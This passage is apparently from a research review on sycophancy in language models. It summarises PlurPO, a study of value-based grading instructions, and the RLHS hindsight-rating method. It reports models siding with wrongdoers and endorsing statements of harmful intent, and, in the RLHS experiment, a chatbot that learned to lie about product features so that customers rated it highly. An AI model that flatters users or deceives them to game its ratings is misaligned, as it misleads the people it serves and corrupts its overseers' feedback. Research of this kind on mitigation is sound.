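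The researchers tested PlurPO on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. With PlurPO, the model sided with 34.1% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, down from 75.0%. When it was given the same conflict from both sides, it cleared both parties 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%. It also endorsed 3.4% of statements of intent to cause harm, down from 34.4%.

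PlurPO assumes that a model's errors change when it takes another person's point of view. That is plausible for flattery, which favors whoever is asking, but PlurPO would not correct a false belief that the model holds from every point of view. The method's training pairs need no human labels, but it still uses some outside information, because the researchers tuned its prompts and settings on held-out advice questions to match how often human advisers endorse a user's actions.

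A language model that replaces human raters may make the same errors they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and had a language model turn them into grading instructions. They then trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. Instructions that emphasized these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

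### Ratings after the outcome

Raters may favor a bad answer because they cannot yet see what it leads to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer on three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model plays both the customer and the rater.

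When the rater judged the conversation immediately, training steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Satisfaction and utility rose together when the rater learned how the purchase had turned out before judging the conversation, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions met the requirement. In a separate study with human participants, the chatbot trained with hindsight also gave people higher utility and satisfaction.

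The method assumes that the outcome reveals the quality of the advice and that the chatbot can influence how the outcome is reported only through what the customer does. The simulation can contain mistakes, as long as they do not depend on what the chatbot said. Better information also doesn't have to remove the whole bias, because in the flattery example the reward favors frankness once the raters' bonus for flattery falls below 0.5. With a bonus of 0.4 and β = 0.5, KL-regularized training lowers the share of flattering responses from 20% to 17%.

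The results of personal advice are less clear than whether a television has 8K resolution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic answers made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who loses a friend this way may still rate the advice highly a month later, so delaying the rating helps only if people learn how a franker answer would have turned out.

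After the April incident, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. This signal is delayed but no better informed, since people may also return because they enjoy the flattery.
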